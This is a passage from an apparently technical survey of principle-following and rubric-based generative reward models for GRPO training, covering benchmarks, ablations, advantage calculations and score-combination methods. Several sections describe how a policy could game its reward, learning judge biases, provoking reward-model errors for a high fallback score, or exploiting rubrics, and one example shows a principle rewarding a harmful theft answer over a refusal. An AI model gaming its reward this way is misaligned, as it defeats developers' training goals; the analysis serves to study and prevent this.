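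The RM-Bench result is better evidence because the four judges didn't write its answer key. RewardAnything scored 11.4 points higher than Qwen3-8B there, and 10 points higher on the hard part. The comparison is reasonably fair because all the models received the same principle, which put accuracy above length and style, as RM-Bench's answer key does. However, it tests only that one principle.

### Which parts of the training mattered

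The team removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on RABench.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No format reward | 78.5% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No reasoning when scoring | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or scoring | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

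Without principles, the model still gets 67.4% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The principle therefore accounts for 14.5 of the 31.9 points above chance, and general quality could account for most of the rest.

The team attributes the low score for supervised fine-tuning to memorisation and concludes that GRPO generalises better. The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to skip reasoning, since the paper's description of its training lists includes principles, answers, scores and rankings but no written reasoning. It finished 9 points below the untrained Qwen3-8B. Similarly, R3 finished 10 points below its own starting model when Anugraha and colleagues removed the reasoning from its training data, but supervised training improved it when the reasoning was included. A fair comparison with GRPO would need to train the supervised model on judgements that include reasoning.

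The 73.9% result without reasoning comes from a model that was trained with reasoning and then had to score without it. A model trained from the start to give scores directly might do better. Still, a developer who switches off RewardAnything's reasoning to save money loses most of what the training added.

### How the wording of a principle changes the scores

The team also varied the principle on the hard part of RM-Bench, keeping the reward model the same. One set of principles changed the priority of length relative to correctness. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when length could break ties between equally correct answers. It was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. A model that follows principles should score lower in that case, because the wrong answers in this test are often the longer ones.

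Another set varied how clearly the principle stated its aims. The first version was vague, "Good responses are preferred." The second listed aims without ranking them, "Good responses should be accurate and detailed." The third put correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and added that a short correct answer always beats a detailed wrong one. The third version did best, and the unranked list could do worse than the vague version.

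*RewardAnything* suggests that a list of aims with no guidance on how to balance them confuses the model. But the model may have followed the list correctly, since the list asked for detail and the wrong answers had more of it. The third version is also weak evidence, because its last rule almost states the test's answer key. The experiment supports the narrower advice that a principle should state which aim takes priority when two can conflict. *RewardAnything* didn't study how small changes in phrasing affect the scores, or whether someone could manipulate the model through the principle.

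A principle that doesn't mention safety can lead the model to favour a harmful answer. In one example from the paper, the principle asked for gentle teasing, and the user asked how to steal a PlayStation. A polite refusal with legal alternatives scored 1 out of 5 because it wasn't playful, while an answer that opened playfully and then listed tools for the theft scored 2. RewardAnything's instructions prohibit endorsing harmful content, but they put the principle above general preferences. A developer who replaces a standard reward model with this one would need to write safety into the principle, even if the aim is only to change the tone.

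The same output contradicts itself by ranking the refusal above the answer with the tools but scoring it below. Training on the scores would push the policy towards the harmful answer, while training on the ranking would push it away. The format reward was meant to prevent such contradictions but didn't here, so it's worth checking for them before using the scores. To guard against another kind of error, the *RewardAnything* code hides the answers' names and shuffles the answers before each call, according to the project page.

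### Later tests with criteria written by people

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists RABench alongside five other benchmarks that supply criteria or extra context. *RubricBench* (March 2026) is probably the most informative for a developer, because it tests writing good criteria separately from following them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, without seeing the answers. They tested the same judges with no rubric, with rubrics the judges wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubrics.

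| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The scores without a rubric are low because the team chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the differences between columns are more meaningful. Across the seven judges in the full comparison, human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over rubrics the judges wrote themselves. DeepSeek's test with filtered principles had also suggested that better criteria improve accuracy, but its filter depended on the answer key, whereas these experts wrote their criteria without seeing the answers.

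More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight. The methods for generating rubrics recovered at most 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, while the generated rubric checks the arithmetic and so gives a higher score to an answer that makes up a rate of 3%. The gap between generated and human rubrics was largest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones, which stated when the answer should be a refusal.

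These results favour having people write the principles, at least for safety. They also show that current models can follow principles they didn't write, though not perfectly. With the human rubrics, judges sometimes noted that an answer broke an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, a judge found that both answers failed a compulsory criterion and picked the one that met four of the five items. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which criteria are compulsory or giving the criteria explicit weights, so that the judge doesn't have to decide how important each one is.

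## Mid-2025: putting such a model into GRPO training, and turning its scores into updates

The benchmarks for generative reward models only test verdicts on finished answers. *RewardAnything* also uses its model to train a policy with GRPO, and a single written principle is the only source of reward. The experiment is small, but it replaces the standard reward model entirely and includes a comparison run with a standard one.

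### One principle against a standard reward model

The policy was Qwen3-8B, which the team had also used as the base model for RewardAnything. The team took 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, but none of its preference labels. Under the principle, safety came first, but "overly sensitive" refusals of harmless or borderline requests were not to be encouraged. Warmth, suitable humour and real helpfulness came next, with equal weight, and content and tone mattered more than presentation.

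For the comparison run, the team used the same prompts and GRPO set-up with Skywork's standard reward model. That model had the best safety score on RM-Bench, 96.0% compared with RewardAnything's 90.2%.

The team tested refusals on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork-trained policy. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals included sympathy and alternatives. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its answers also clearly beat those of the other two models.

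In the paper's example, a user asks how to slash an ex-partner's tyres. The Skywork-trained policy refuses in about 40 words and mentions the legal consequences. The original Qwen3-8B uses about 60 words and suggests talking to a friend or counsellor. The policy trained with the principle uses about 120 words, acknowledges the user's anger, recommends professional help and ends with encouragement and a seedling emoji. Its tone matches the principle, though the last lines slightly resemble the stock reassurance that Anthropic's overtrained policies added in 2022.

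This is reasonable evidence that a developer can write a new principle, run GRPO with no other reward, and get a policy that moves in the intended direction without collapsing. It is weaker evidence that the principle beats a standard reward model. Each safe prompt on XSTest accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so a slight drop in refusals may reflect only a handful of prompts. The Skywork model also never received the principle, which asked for warmth, so it rewarded whatever its training data had favoured.

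Another problem with the MT-Bench result is that its judge, GPT-4.1, was one of the four whose scores RewardAnything had learned to imitate. A policy trained on RewardAnything's scores should therefore do well with that judge. Language-model judges may also favour long answers, and if the tyre example is typical, the winning policy wrote longer ones.

Two inexpensive controls would have helped. One is a second training run with RewardAnything and a different principle, such as a preference for brief, formal refusals. If the two policies differed in the expected ways, the principle's text would have to be the cause. The other is the original Qwen3-8B with the principle in its prompt. Qwen3-8B can follow instructions, and if the prompt alone made it behave like the trained policy, there would be little reason to train it.

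### The new scoring step

A standard reward model scores each rollout by itself. RewardAnything can score a whole GRPO group at once, which changes the middle of the training step:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The code replaces any informative names with neutral labels and shuffles the answers.
3. It sends the principle, the prompt and all the answers to the reward model in one call.
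4. The reward model reasons briefly, then writes a score from 1 to 5 for each label and a ranking from best to worst.
5. The code reads the scores, matches them to the original answers and computes the advantages as before.

RewardAnything's standing instructions define a scoring scale on which 5 means perfect adherence to the principle and excellent quality, 3 means basic adherence, and 1 means poor adherence or a contradiction. The model is also instructed to use the full range when answers differ a lot, and to break ties in the ranking.

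The project page for *RewardAnything* gives a simpler example for a "PPO-style training loop", which sends one answer per call. The same code works in a GRPO pipeline, but it loses the comparison between answers that the reward model was trained to make.

### Call counts

For a group of ten answers, comparing every pair takes 45 reward model calls, scoring each answer separately takes ten, and listwise scoring takes one. The amount of text differs less than the number of calls. If the principle and prompt total 200 tokens and each answer is 150 tokens, the reward model processes 22,500 tokens for the pairs, 3,500 for the separate scores and 1,700 for the list.

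The model also has to write a judgement in each call, and writing is slower than reading. A listwise judgement of ten answers will be longer than a judgement of one, so ten separate calls run in parallel may finish sooner, even though they use more computation in total. Pairwise scoring still takes a lot of computation, especially if the model reasons at length about each pair.

### What a five-point scale does to the updates

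GRPO's normalisation gives odd results when only five scores are possible. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight. The last column sums their absolute values, as a rough measure of how strongly the group updates the policy.

| Scores | Advantages | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 4s | All 0 | 0 |
| Seven 4s, one 5 | −0.38 for each 4, 2.65 for the 5 | 5.3 |
| Seven 1s, one 5 | −0.38 for each 1, 2.65 for the 5 | 5.3 |
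| Six 4s, one 3, one 5 | 0 for each 4, −2 for the 3, 2 for the 5 | 4 |
| Four 4s, four 5s | −1 for each 4, 1 for each 5 | 8 |

Eight equal scores give no update, even if the answers differ in ways the scale is too coarse to show. If one answer scores a point higher than the rest, its advantage is 2.65. The advantages in the second and third rows are identical, so GRPO updates on a marginal winner as strongly as on the only good answer in a bad group. The effect is stronger in larger groups. When one answer out of G scores higher than the rest, its advantage is √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of 16.

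The even split in the last row produces the largest overall update. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a related result for versions of GRPO that use rewards of 1 and −1 and have no KL penalty. It shows that the largest possible gradient from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, and peaks when half the answers succeed. The calculation also applies to a group of 4s and 5s, since normalisation turns any two scores into the same pair of advantages. A lone 5 concentrates the update on one answer, which is a problem if the judge was wrong about that answer, but it doesn't make the whole update unusually large.

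Suppose eight answers all deserve a 4, but the judge has a 5% chance of giving each one a stray 5. About a third of such groups will contain at least one 5 and produce an update based only on the judge's error. Updates from random errors cancel out over time and only slow training, but if the judge gives stray 5s more often to answers with, say, a confident opening, the policy will learn to write confident openings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attributes the problem to the normalisation itself, which treats every score in a group as equally reliable, and links the resulting amplification to reward hacking.

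Later measurements show that ties are common. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 pointwise evaluators on pairs of research ideas. Language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40–60% of pairs, whereas the paper's own reward models tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer.

Most groups can still be useful when pairs of scores often tie. If a judge gives a 4 with 70% probability and a 3 or 5 with 15% each, two independent scores match 53% of the time, but eight all match only about 6% of the time. Real groups will tie more often, since one policy tends to write similar answers to the same prompt.

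*STAR* (2026), which trains very small models to call software functions, discards groups with identical rewards, following a 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO. This saves the compute needed for the update, but not the compute already used to generate and score the answers. The answers in STAR's discarded groups are either all entirely wrong or all perfectly correct, so there is nothing to rank. When written judgements give all eight answers in a group a 4, however, some answers may still be better than others.

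### Finer scores and repeated judgements

The most obvious remedy is a finer scale, such as marks out of 100. But RewardAnything was trained on scores between 1 and 5, so a developer would have to check that it uses the extra marks sensibly. Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 then gives 4.4. This suits a model that outputs its score immediately, as Sparrow's rule model did with its yes-or-no answers. A model that has first written an explanation of why an answer deserves a 4 will put nearly all the probability on 4, so averaging will barely change the score.

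Averaging repeated judgements also reduces ties when the reward model writes out its reasoning. *IRPM* (2026) tested a pointwise generative reward model that gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight judgements per answer cut this to 0.47%.

However, fewer ties aren't always better for GRPO. If the judge scores each of the eight answers from the earlier example eight times, and gives one stray 5 among 64 scores that should all be 4, seven answers average 4 and the other averages 4.125. The advantages are still −0.38 and 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the eightfold reduction in error from averaging.

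Averaging helps when the answers really differ, because it makes the differences stand out more from the noise. A developer could skip nearly tied groups, where the spread in scores is no larger than the judge's own variation. That variation is easy to estimate by scoring some groups twice. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also works, because the stray mark then gives an advantage of 0.11 after averaging, compared with 0.88 from a single judgement.

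### Breaking ties with the ranking

RewardAnything already writes a ranking, so breaking ties needs no extra calls. One way is to add a small bonus for every answer ranked lower:

r(i) = s(i) + 0.1 × (number of answers ranked below i),

where s(i) is the written score. In a group of eight the bonus is at most 0.7, so it can't reverse a difference of one point. (Larger groups need a smaller step.) With seven 4s and one 5, the top answer's advantage falls slightly, from 2.65 to 2.45, while the others now range from 0.25 to −0.95 instead of all getting −0.38.

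When every answer in a group has the same score, the bonus alone determines the advantages. Eight answers that all score 4 get advantages evenly spaced from 1.53 to −1.53, and shrinking the bonus doesn't change them, because the normalisation scales it back up. This is an improvement only if the ranking reflects real differences between the answers. RewardAnything's instructions require it to rank tied answers, so it will produce an order even when there is no basis for one. Ranking the answers twice, shuffled differently each time, would show which parts of the order are stable.

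### Rewards made from comparisons alone

In *RRC* (August 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when the reward comes only from rankings. They trained a standard and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 comparisons. The generative model was clearly better at picking the better of two answers, but policies trained on its scores with GRPO improved only a little more than those trained on the standard model's scores. Neither model received a changeable principle, so the experiment tests generative scoring, not the ability to follow a principle.

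Such a model usually scores each rollout by comparing it with one reference answer and taking the probability that the rollout wins. Wang and colleagues found that this probability often collapses when the model reasons first. Once the model has picked a winner in its reasoning, the score is close to 0 or 1, which is even coarser than a five-point scale.

They tried two alternatives. In the first, the reward model compares the answers in a group with one another, and each answer's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. In the second, it compares every answer with a set of anchors, which are answers that a fixed reference policy generated beforehand. The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to reason before answering and scored by reward models of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 test open-ended chat, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and MMLU-Redux tests knowledge.

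| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Standard reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Generative model, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| The same, eight votes per comparison | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
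| The same, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

The ranking-based rewards beat both the standard reward model and the generative model's probabilities on all four tests. The gains on mathematics make it less likely that the policies only learned to score well with chat judges. On MMLU-Redux, ranking without votes did better mainly by avoiding the drop that the other two rewards caused. Because the generative baseline was a probability, the experiment doesn't show that rankings also beat written scores from 1 to 5.

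Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another. Suppose each pair of answers gets eight votes, and A beats B 7–1, B beats C 6–2, and C beats A 5–3. Each answer has one win, so counting wins gives a three-way tie. Wang and colleagues resolve such loops by dropping the verdicts with the least support. Dropping C's win over A ranks A first, B second and C third. A listwise call can't produce a loop because it returns a single ranking, but that ranking doesn't show that the model was uncertain.

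When the verdicts are consistent, counting wins doesn't seem to reflect how far apart the answers are, though Wang and colleagues argue that it does. Eight answers then always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless, so the advantages always run from 1.53 to −1.53. Comparing answers with anchors does capture some of this difference, because eight equally good answers should beat roughly the same anchors and get roughly the same reward. But a policy that improves enough will beat every anchor every time, and then all its answers tie again.

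Using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs of answers only when there are few anchors, though the paper also presents it as the method that needs less compute. For eight answers, comparing all pairs takes 28 calls, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64. For 16 answers, the two methods take 120 and 128 calls. With eight votes per comparison, all of these counts are eight times larger. Performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256 anchors, and Wang and colleagues suspect the anchors had become too similar to add much.

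### Why the group makes a better baseline than a value model

Listwise scores depend on the call that produced them. One call may give four answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, while another may give the same answers 3, 4, 4 and 5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so both calls produce the same advantages.

In PPO, a strict or lenient call causes the same problem as a strict or lenient selection of principles did in SALMON. The value model can't predict which kind of call will be made, so it outputs the average, 3.5, and the two middle answers get −0.5 from the strict call and 0.5 from the lenient one.

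*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end of an answer, the group's average reward estimates what a value model would otherwise have to predict before the answer begins. *BiasGRPO* (2026), on reducing social bias in language models, similarly argues that for subjective rewards, PPO's advantage is noisy because it depends on one score and a value model that may be unreliable.

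GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline and reinforces only answers that score above it, so a reward model that puts two answers in the wrong order can push the policy in the wrong direction. *GRRM* (2026) makes this point about machine translation and concludes that reward models for GRPO should be good at ranking candidates within a group.

The cancellation also works only if all the answers go into the same call. RewardAnything trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, so a developer with long answers may need to split a group. Suppose eight equally good answers go into two calls of four, and one call scores its answers a point higher. The scores are then 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the advantages are −1 and 1 even though the answers are equally good. Subtracting each call's mean removes this offset, but also any real difference in average quality between the two halves.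 Including the same one or two answers in both calls lets the code align the two scales.

### Failed calls and the order of the answers

A generative reward model sometimes produces output the code can't parse, for example when it reaches its output limit before giving the scores. In pointwise scoring, this loses the score for one answer, but in listwise scoring it may lose the scores for the whole group.

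The example on the *RewardAnything* project page returns 0 when a score is missing, which is below the bottom of the scale. If all eight scores in a GRPO group are missing, the zeros produce no update. But if seven answers score 4 and the eighth gets a 0 because of a formatting error, the eighth answer's advantage is −2.65, and training pushes the policy away from what may have been a good answer. In PPO, a 0 would give an answer an advantage of about −4 if the value model had predicted a score of 4.

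A fallback of 3 has the opposite risk. If the other answers in the group score 2, an answer that causes a reward model error would get the highest score, and the policy could learn to cause errors. It is safer to repeat the call with the answers in a new order and, if that fails, leave the answer out of both the mean and the update. The same steps work for outputs whose scores and ranking disagree, as in the PlayStation example. It is also worth logging the failures, because dropping them could remove all the longest answers from training without anyone noticing.

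The answers in a GRPO group should be shuffled before judging because their order can affect their scores. Although the answers are independent samples, the short ones come first if the code collects them as the policy finishes them, and a judge that favours the first position would then reward brevity. Shuffling turns this bias into noise, but in any single group a favoured first answer can still get the only 5. Averaging over several shuffled calls reduces the effect, and with eight answers, eight calls are enough to put each answer in every position once.

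### Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

Benchmarks count how often a reward model orders two answers correctly and ignore the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what the gap does to training. For a given prompt and policy, they define reward variance as

Var(r) = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ], with y and y′ drawn independently from the policy.

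It is large when the reward model clearly separates the answers that the policy is likely to write. Their first theorem gives a minimum for the time training needs to raise the average reward by a set amount, and this minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

If all the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. The result holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score.

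A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. It covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For such a policy, there is always a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks nearly every pair wrong but improves it faster. The second model can do this by giving one very good answer a high score and making all its mistakes among answers that hardly matter. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy reward with higher variance could even work better than the true reward.

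The theorems describe plain RLHF training, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division enlarges small gaps, so a scalar reward model can give answers similar scores without making the updates small. The division still can't separate answers with identical scores. Razin and colleagues' experiments included GRPO, and they report that the practical conclusions held there too.

Score variances are easy to misread because they depend on the scale of the scores. *RewardAnything* reports variances on RABench of 123.04 for the Skywork model, 3.03 for FsfairX and 1.46 for RewardAnything, and cites Razin and colleagues in describing high variance as an advantage of pointwise scoring. But multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and gives the policy no new information, which is why Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards in their experiments. The Skywork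 model had by far the highest variance but was right on only 63.0% of RABench's pairs. A better comparison is between models on the same 1–5 scale, where RewardAnything's 1.46 is higher than the 1.06 of Qwen3-8B before training, so it does spread its scores more widely.

Even that figure comes from answers by ten different language models, which vary much more than eight answers from one policy do. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another, because it may separate the first policy's answers but not the second's. The same can happen as a single policy improves, since a judge that separates 2s from 4s early in training may later give almost every answer a 5.

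*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) works out what this means for a pipeline that combines a judge's score with an automatic check of whether the result works. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the developer pays for the judge but only the check affects the ranking. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) accordingly requires the reward to vary whenever answers differ in quality, and to keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail. A developer can test for this before training by scoring a few hundred groups from the actual policy and counting how many are tied, then repeat the count during training.

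## From mid-2025: criteria written for each prompt, and how their scores are combined

RewardAnything judged all 2,000 training prompts by a single principle. That can work for tone or caution, but "be accurate" doesn't specify the correct dose of a drug. From mid-2025 several teams used separate criteria for each prompt, which adds a stage before scoring. A person or a model writes a rubric for the prompt, and the training code stores it and passes it to the judge with every rollout for that prompt. The developer may have to revise the rubric if the policy learns to exploit it. Shan and Shao describe a fixed list of principles as a prior about what matters, set before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as the version of that prior for one prompt.

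Each prompt always comes with the same rubric, so all the answers in a GRPO group are scored against the same criteria, and a PPO value model can learn from the prompt how strict the scoring will be. Combining the scores is harder, because a rubric produces perhaps eight per answer and both algorithms need a single number.

### Rubrics from reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They gave the models each question and a reference answer, and the models listed criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

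One question concerns a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. A standard formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 over the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, which are applying the formula and recommending about 150. It also has three important criteria, covering the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data, plus one optional criterion and one pitfall. A judge can check criteria this specific without knowing much medicine, but any mistake in the reference answer carries over to the reward.

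The team at Scale AI tried two ways of getting a single reward. In the first, GPT-4o-mini checks each criterion separately and the code computes a weighted average,

r(x, y) = (w₁·c₁ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In the second, GPT-4o-mini reads the whole rubric, labels included, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. With 16 answers per prompt, the first method takes about 120 judgements and the second takes 16.

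The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The single rating worked best overall, beating a rating given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

A second experiment helps show where the gain comes from. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using a single rating each time.

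| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the fourth, and rewriting it as a rubric adds the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so a policy trained on similar lists probably has an advantage there.

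RubricBench found that judges did far better with human rubrics than with their own. Here a model that had seen the reference answer wrote rubrics as useful as the human ones. Perhaps models can write criteria well enough but often don't know what the right answer should contain.

Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording may also be at fault. They weight every pitfall as if it described good behaviour, so an answer that meets it earns points. But the pitfall in the acidosis rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", and a judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out. This problem is worth checking for when rubrics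 are generated automatically.

### Rubrics and rules from existing comparisons

Many developers don't have reference answers but do have the comparisons that trained their standard reward model. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, turns these comparisons into rubrics. A language model is given a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules, which are explicit in the prompt, and others are principles, which are implicit. In one example, the task is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The better answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to make the sentence negative, and one of the principles is to leave the rest of its meaning unchanged.

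The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the wrong answer wins. This check would still keep a rubric that favours the right answer for an irrelevant reason, such as its length. The team used the surviving rubrics to train two eight-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't tailor the criteria to an answer, and the other compares two answers using that rubric. Together they averaged 70.1% on a collection of reward model benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the base model doing both jobs without this training.

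The evidence from policy training is more limited. OpenRubrics used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers without scoring new rollouts. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6% to 23.8%, compared with 22.5% when a standard reward model chose the pairs. Its average on two chat benchmarks was 48.6, compared with 47.9 with Skywork's standard model. OpenRubrics leaves online RLHF for future work. A GRPO pipeline would also have to convert the pairwise verdicts into a score for each answer.

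Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extract one set of rules for all prompts. They gave DeepSeek-R1 256 comparisons, asked it to justify each preference, and had it extract rules from its own reasoning. It then merged duplicates, which cut the list to 1–2% of its original length. During GRPO training, a small Llama model checks each rule, and the share of rules an answer satisfies becomes its rule score. As in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, this score is added to that of an existing reward model:

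R = r(x, y) + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5.

The constants bring the rule score to about the same size as the reward model's. GRPO cancels the −7.5. Wang and Xiong sampled only two answers per prompt, and with two answers GRPO's advantages are always equal and opposite, and their size doesn't depend on the gap between the scores, so the factor of 10 only decides which answer wins when the reward model and the rules disagree.

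After correcting for length, the trained policy won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO with the same reward model and no rules won 15.1%, and the best of the other baselines won 16.8%. However, the checking prompt also required each answer to be concise. In the paper's results table, removing that requirement lowered the win rate to 16.5%, and removing the scaling as well lowered it to 14.5%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the request for concise answers, which a developer could add without extracting any rules.

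When Wang and Xiong trained for a second pass over the data, plain GRPO's win rate on held-out prompts began to fall, while the policy with rules maintained its win rate. A version of GRPO tuned to limit length also maintained its win rate on those prompts, though it did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Each held-out check used only 128 prompts.

### RLBFF: yes-or-no labels from human comments

A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not why, so the two methods above use a model to infer the reason. NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (September 2025) starts from comments in which people gave their reasons. The comments come from the company's public HelpSteer3 dataset, which has 40,821 prompts with two answers each. Each answer has up to three comments, and more than 7,000 annotators contributed.

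DeepSeek-V3 read each comment and listed the principles it mentioned. For each one it had to quote the supporting words and say whether the answer satisfied the principle. A comment that praised corrected code but asked for more inline comments would give "includes inline comments: no". The team then filtered the results in four steps:

1. They removed principles whose quotation didn't match the comment, which was 2.2% of them.
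2. They removed "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality.
3. They removed the 13.8% that the answer only partly satisfied, since people disagree about what "partly" means.
4. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar, as measured by a text-embedding model.

The last step was by far the strictest, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, or 33,000 after merging those that several annotators shared. They use 1,414 different wordings, most of them a single word such as "clarity". Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority view matched the extracted label in 88.9% of them.

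The team trained two reward models on these labels. Each receives a prompt, one answer and one principle, and the reward is

r(x, y, P) = log p(Yes) − log p(No),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. The first model is based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and answers at once, much as Sparrow's rule model did. The second, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons before it answers. It takes more than ten seconds per judgement, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the first, and needed about 20 times as much computation to train.

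Sparrow used the probability itself as the score. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 points, while a rise from 50% to 59% adds only 0.4. This makes exact ties very rare. It also changes how strongly training favours each answer. If four answers have a 90%, 95%, 97% and 99% chance of satisfying the principle, using the probabilities as rewards gives GRPO advantages of −1.57, −0.07, 0.52 and 1.12. Using log-odds gives −1.27, −0.41, 0.20 and 1.48, so training favours the best answer more strongly. This helps only if the judge's 97% and 99% reflect a real difference.

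The code could cause trouble in other pipelines because it set the reward to −50 whenever "Yes" or "No" was missing from the 20 most likely words, which were all the software returned. An answer that the judge rated as satisfying the principle could apparently receive −50 too, if "Yes" was so probable that "No" fell outside the top 20. In a group with rewards of 3, 4, 5 and −50, the first three advantages are 0.53, 0.58 and 0.62, so a single −50 leaves little difference between the other answers.

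### What PrincipleBench measures

RM-Bench mostly tests correctness, as does JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The team therefore built PrincipleBench from unreleased human labels. It covers seven principles, including clarity, relevance and avoiding repetition. Each of its 487 pairs has one answer that satisfies a given principle and one that doesn't.

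| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, answers at once | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| RLBFF, reasons first | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Standard model, same prompts and answers | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |

(RewardAnything's own paper gives it 86.4% on RM-Bench. The *RLBFF* team found that this figure averages over examples, whereas the benchmark averages over subject areas.)

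The standard reward model is not given the principle, yet it scores only 2.1 points below the best model on PrincipleBench, a difference of about ten pairs. As on RABench, a model can apparently do well by judging overall quality. The labels do at least come from humans, and no language model was trained on them.

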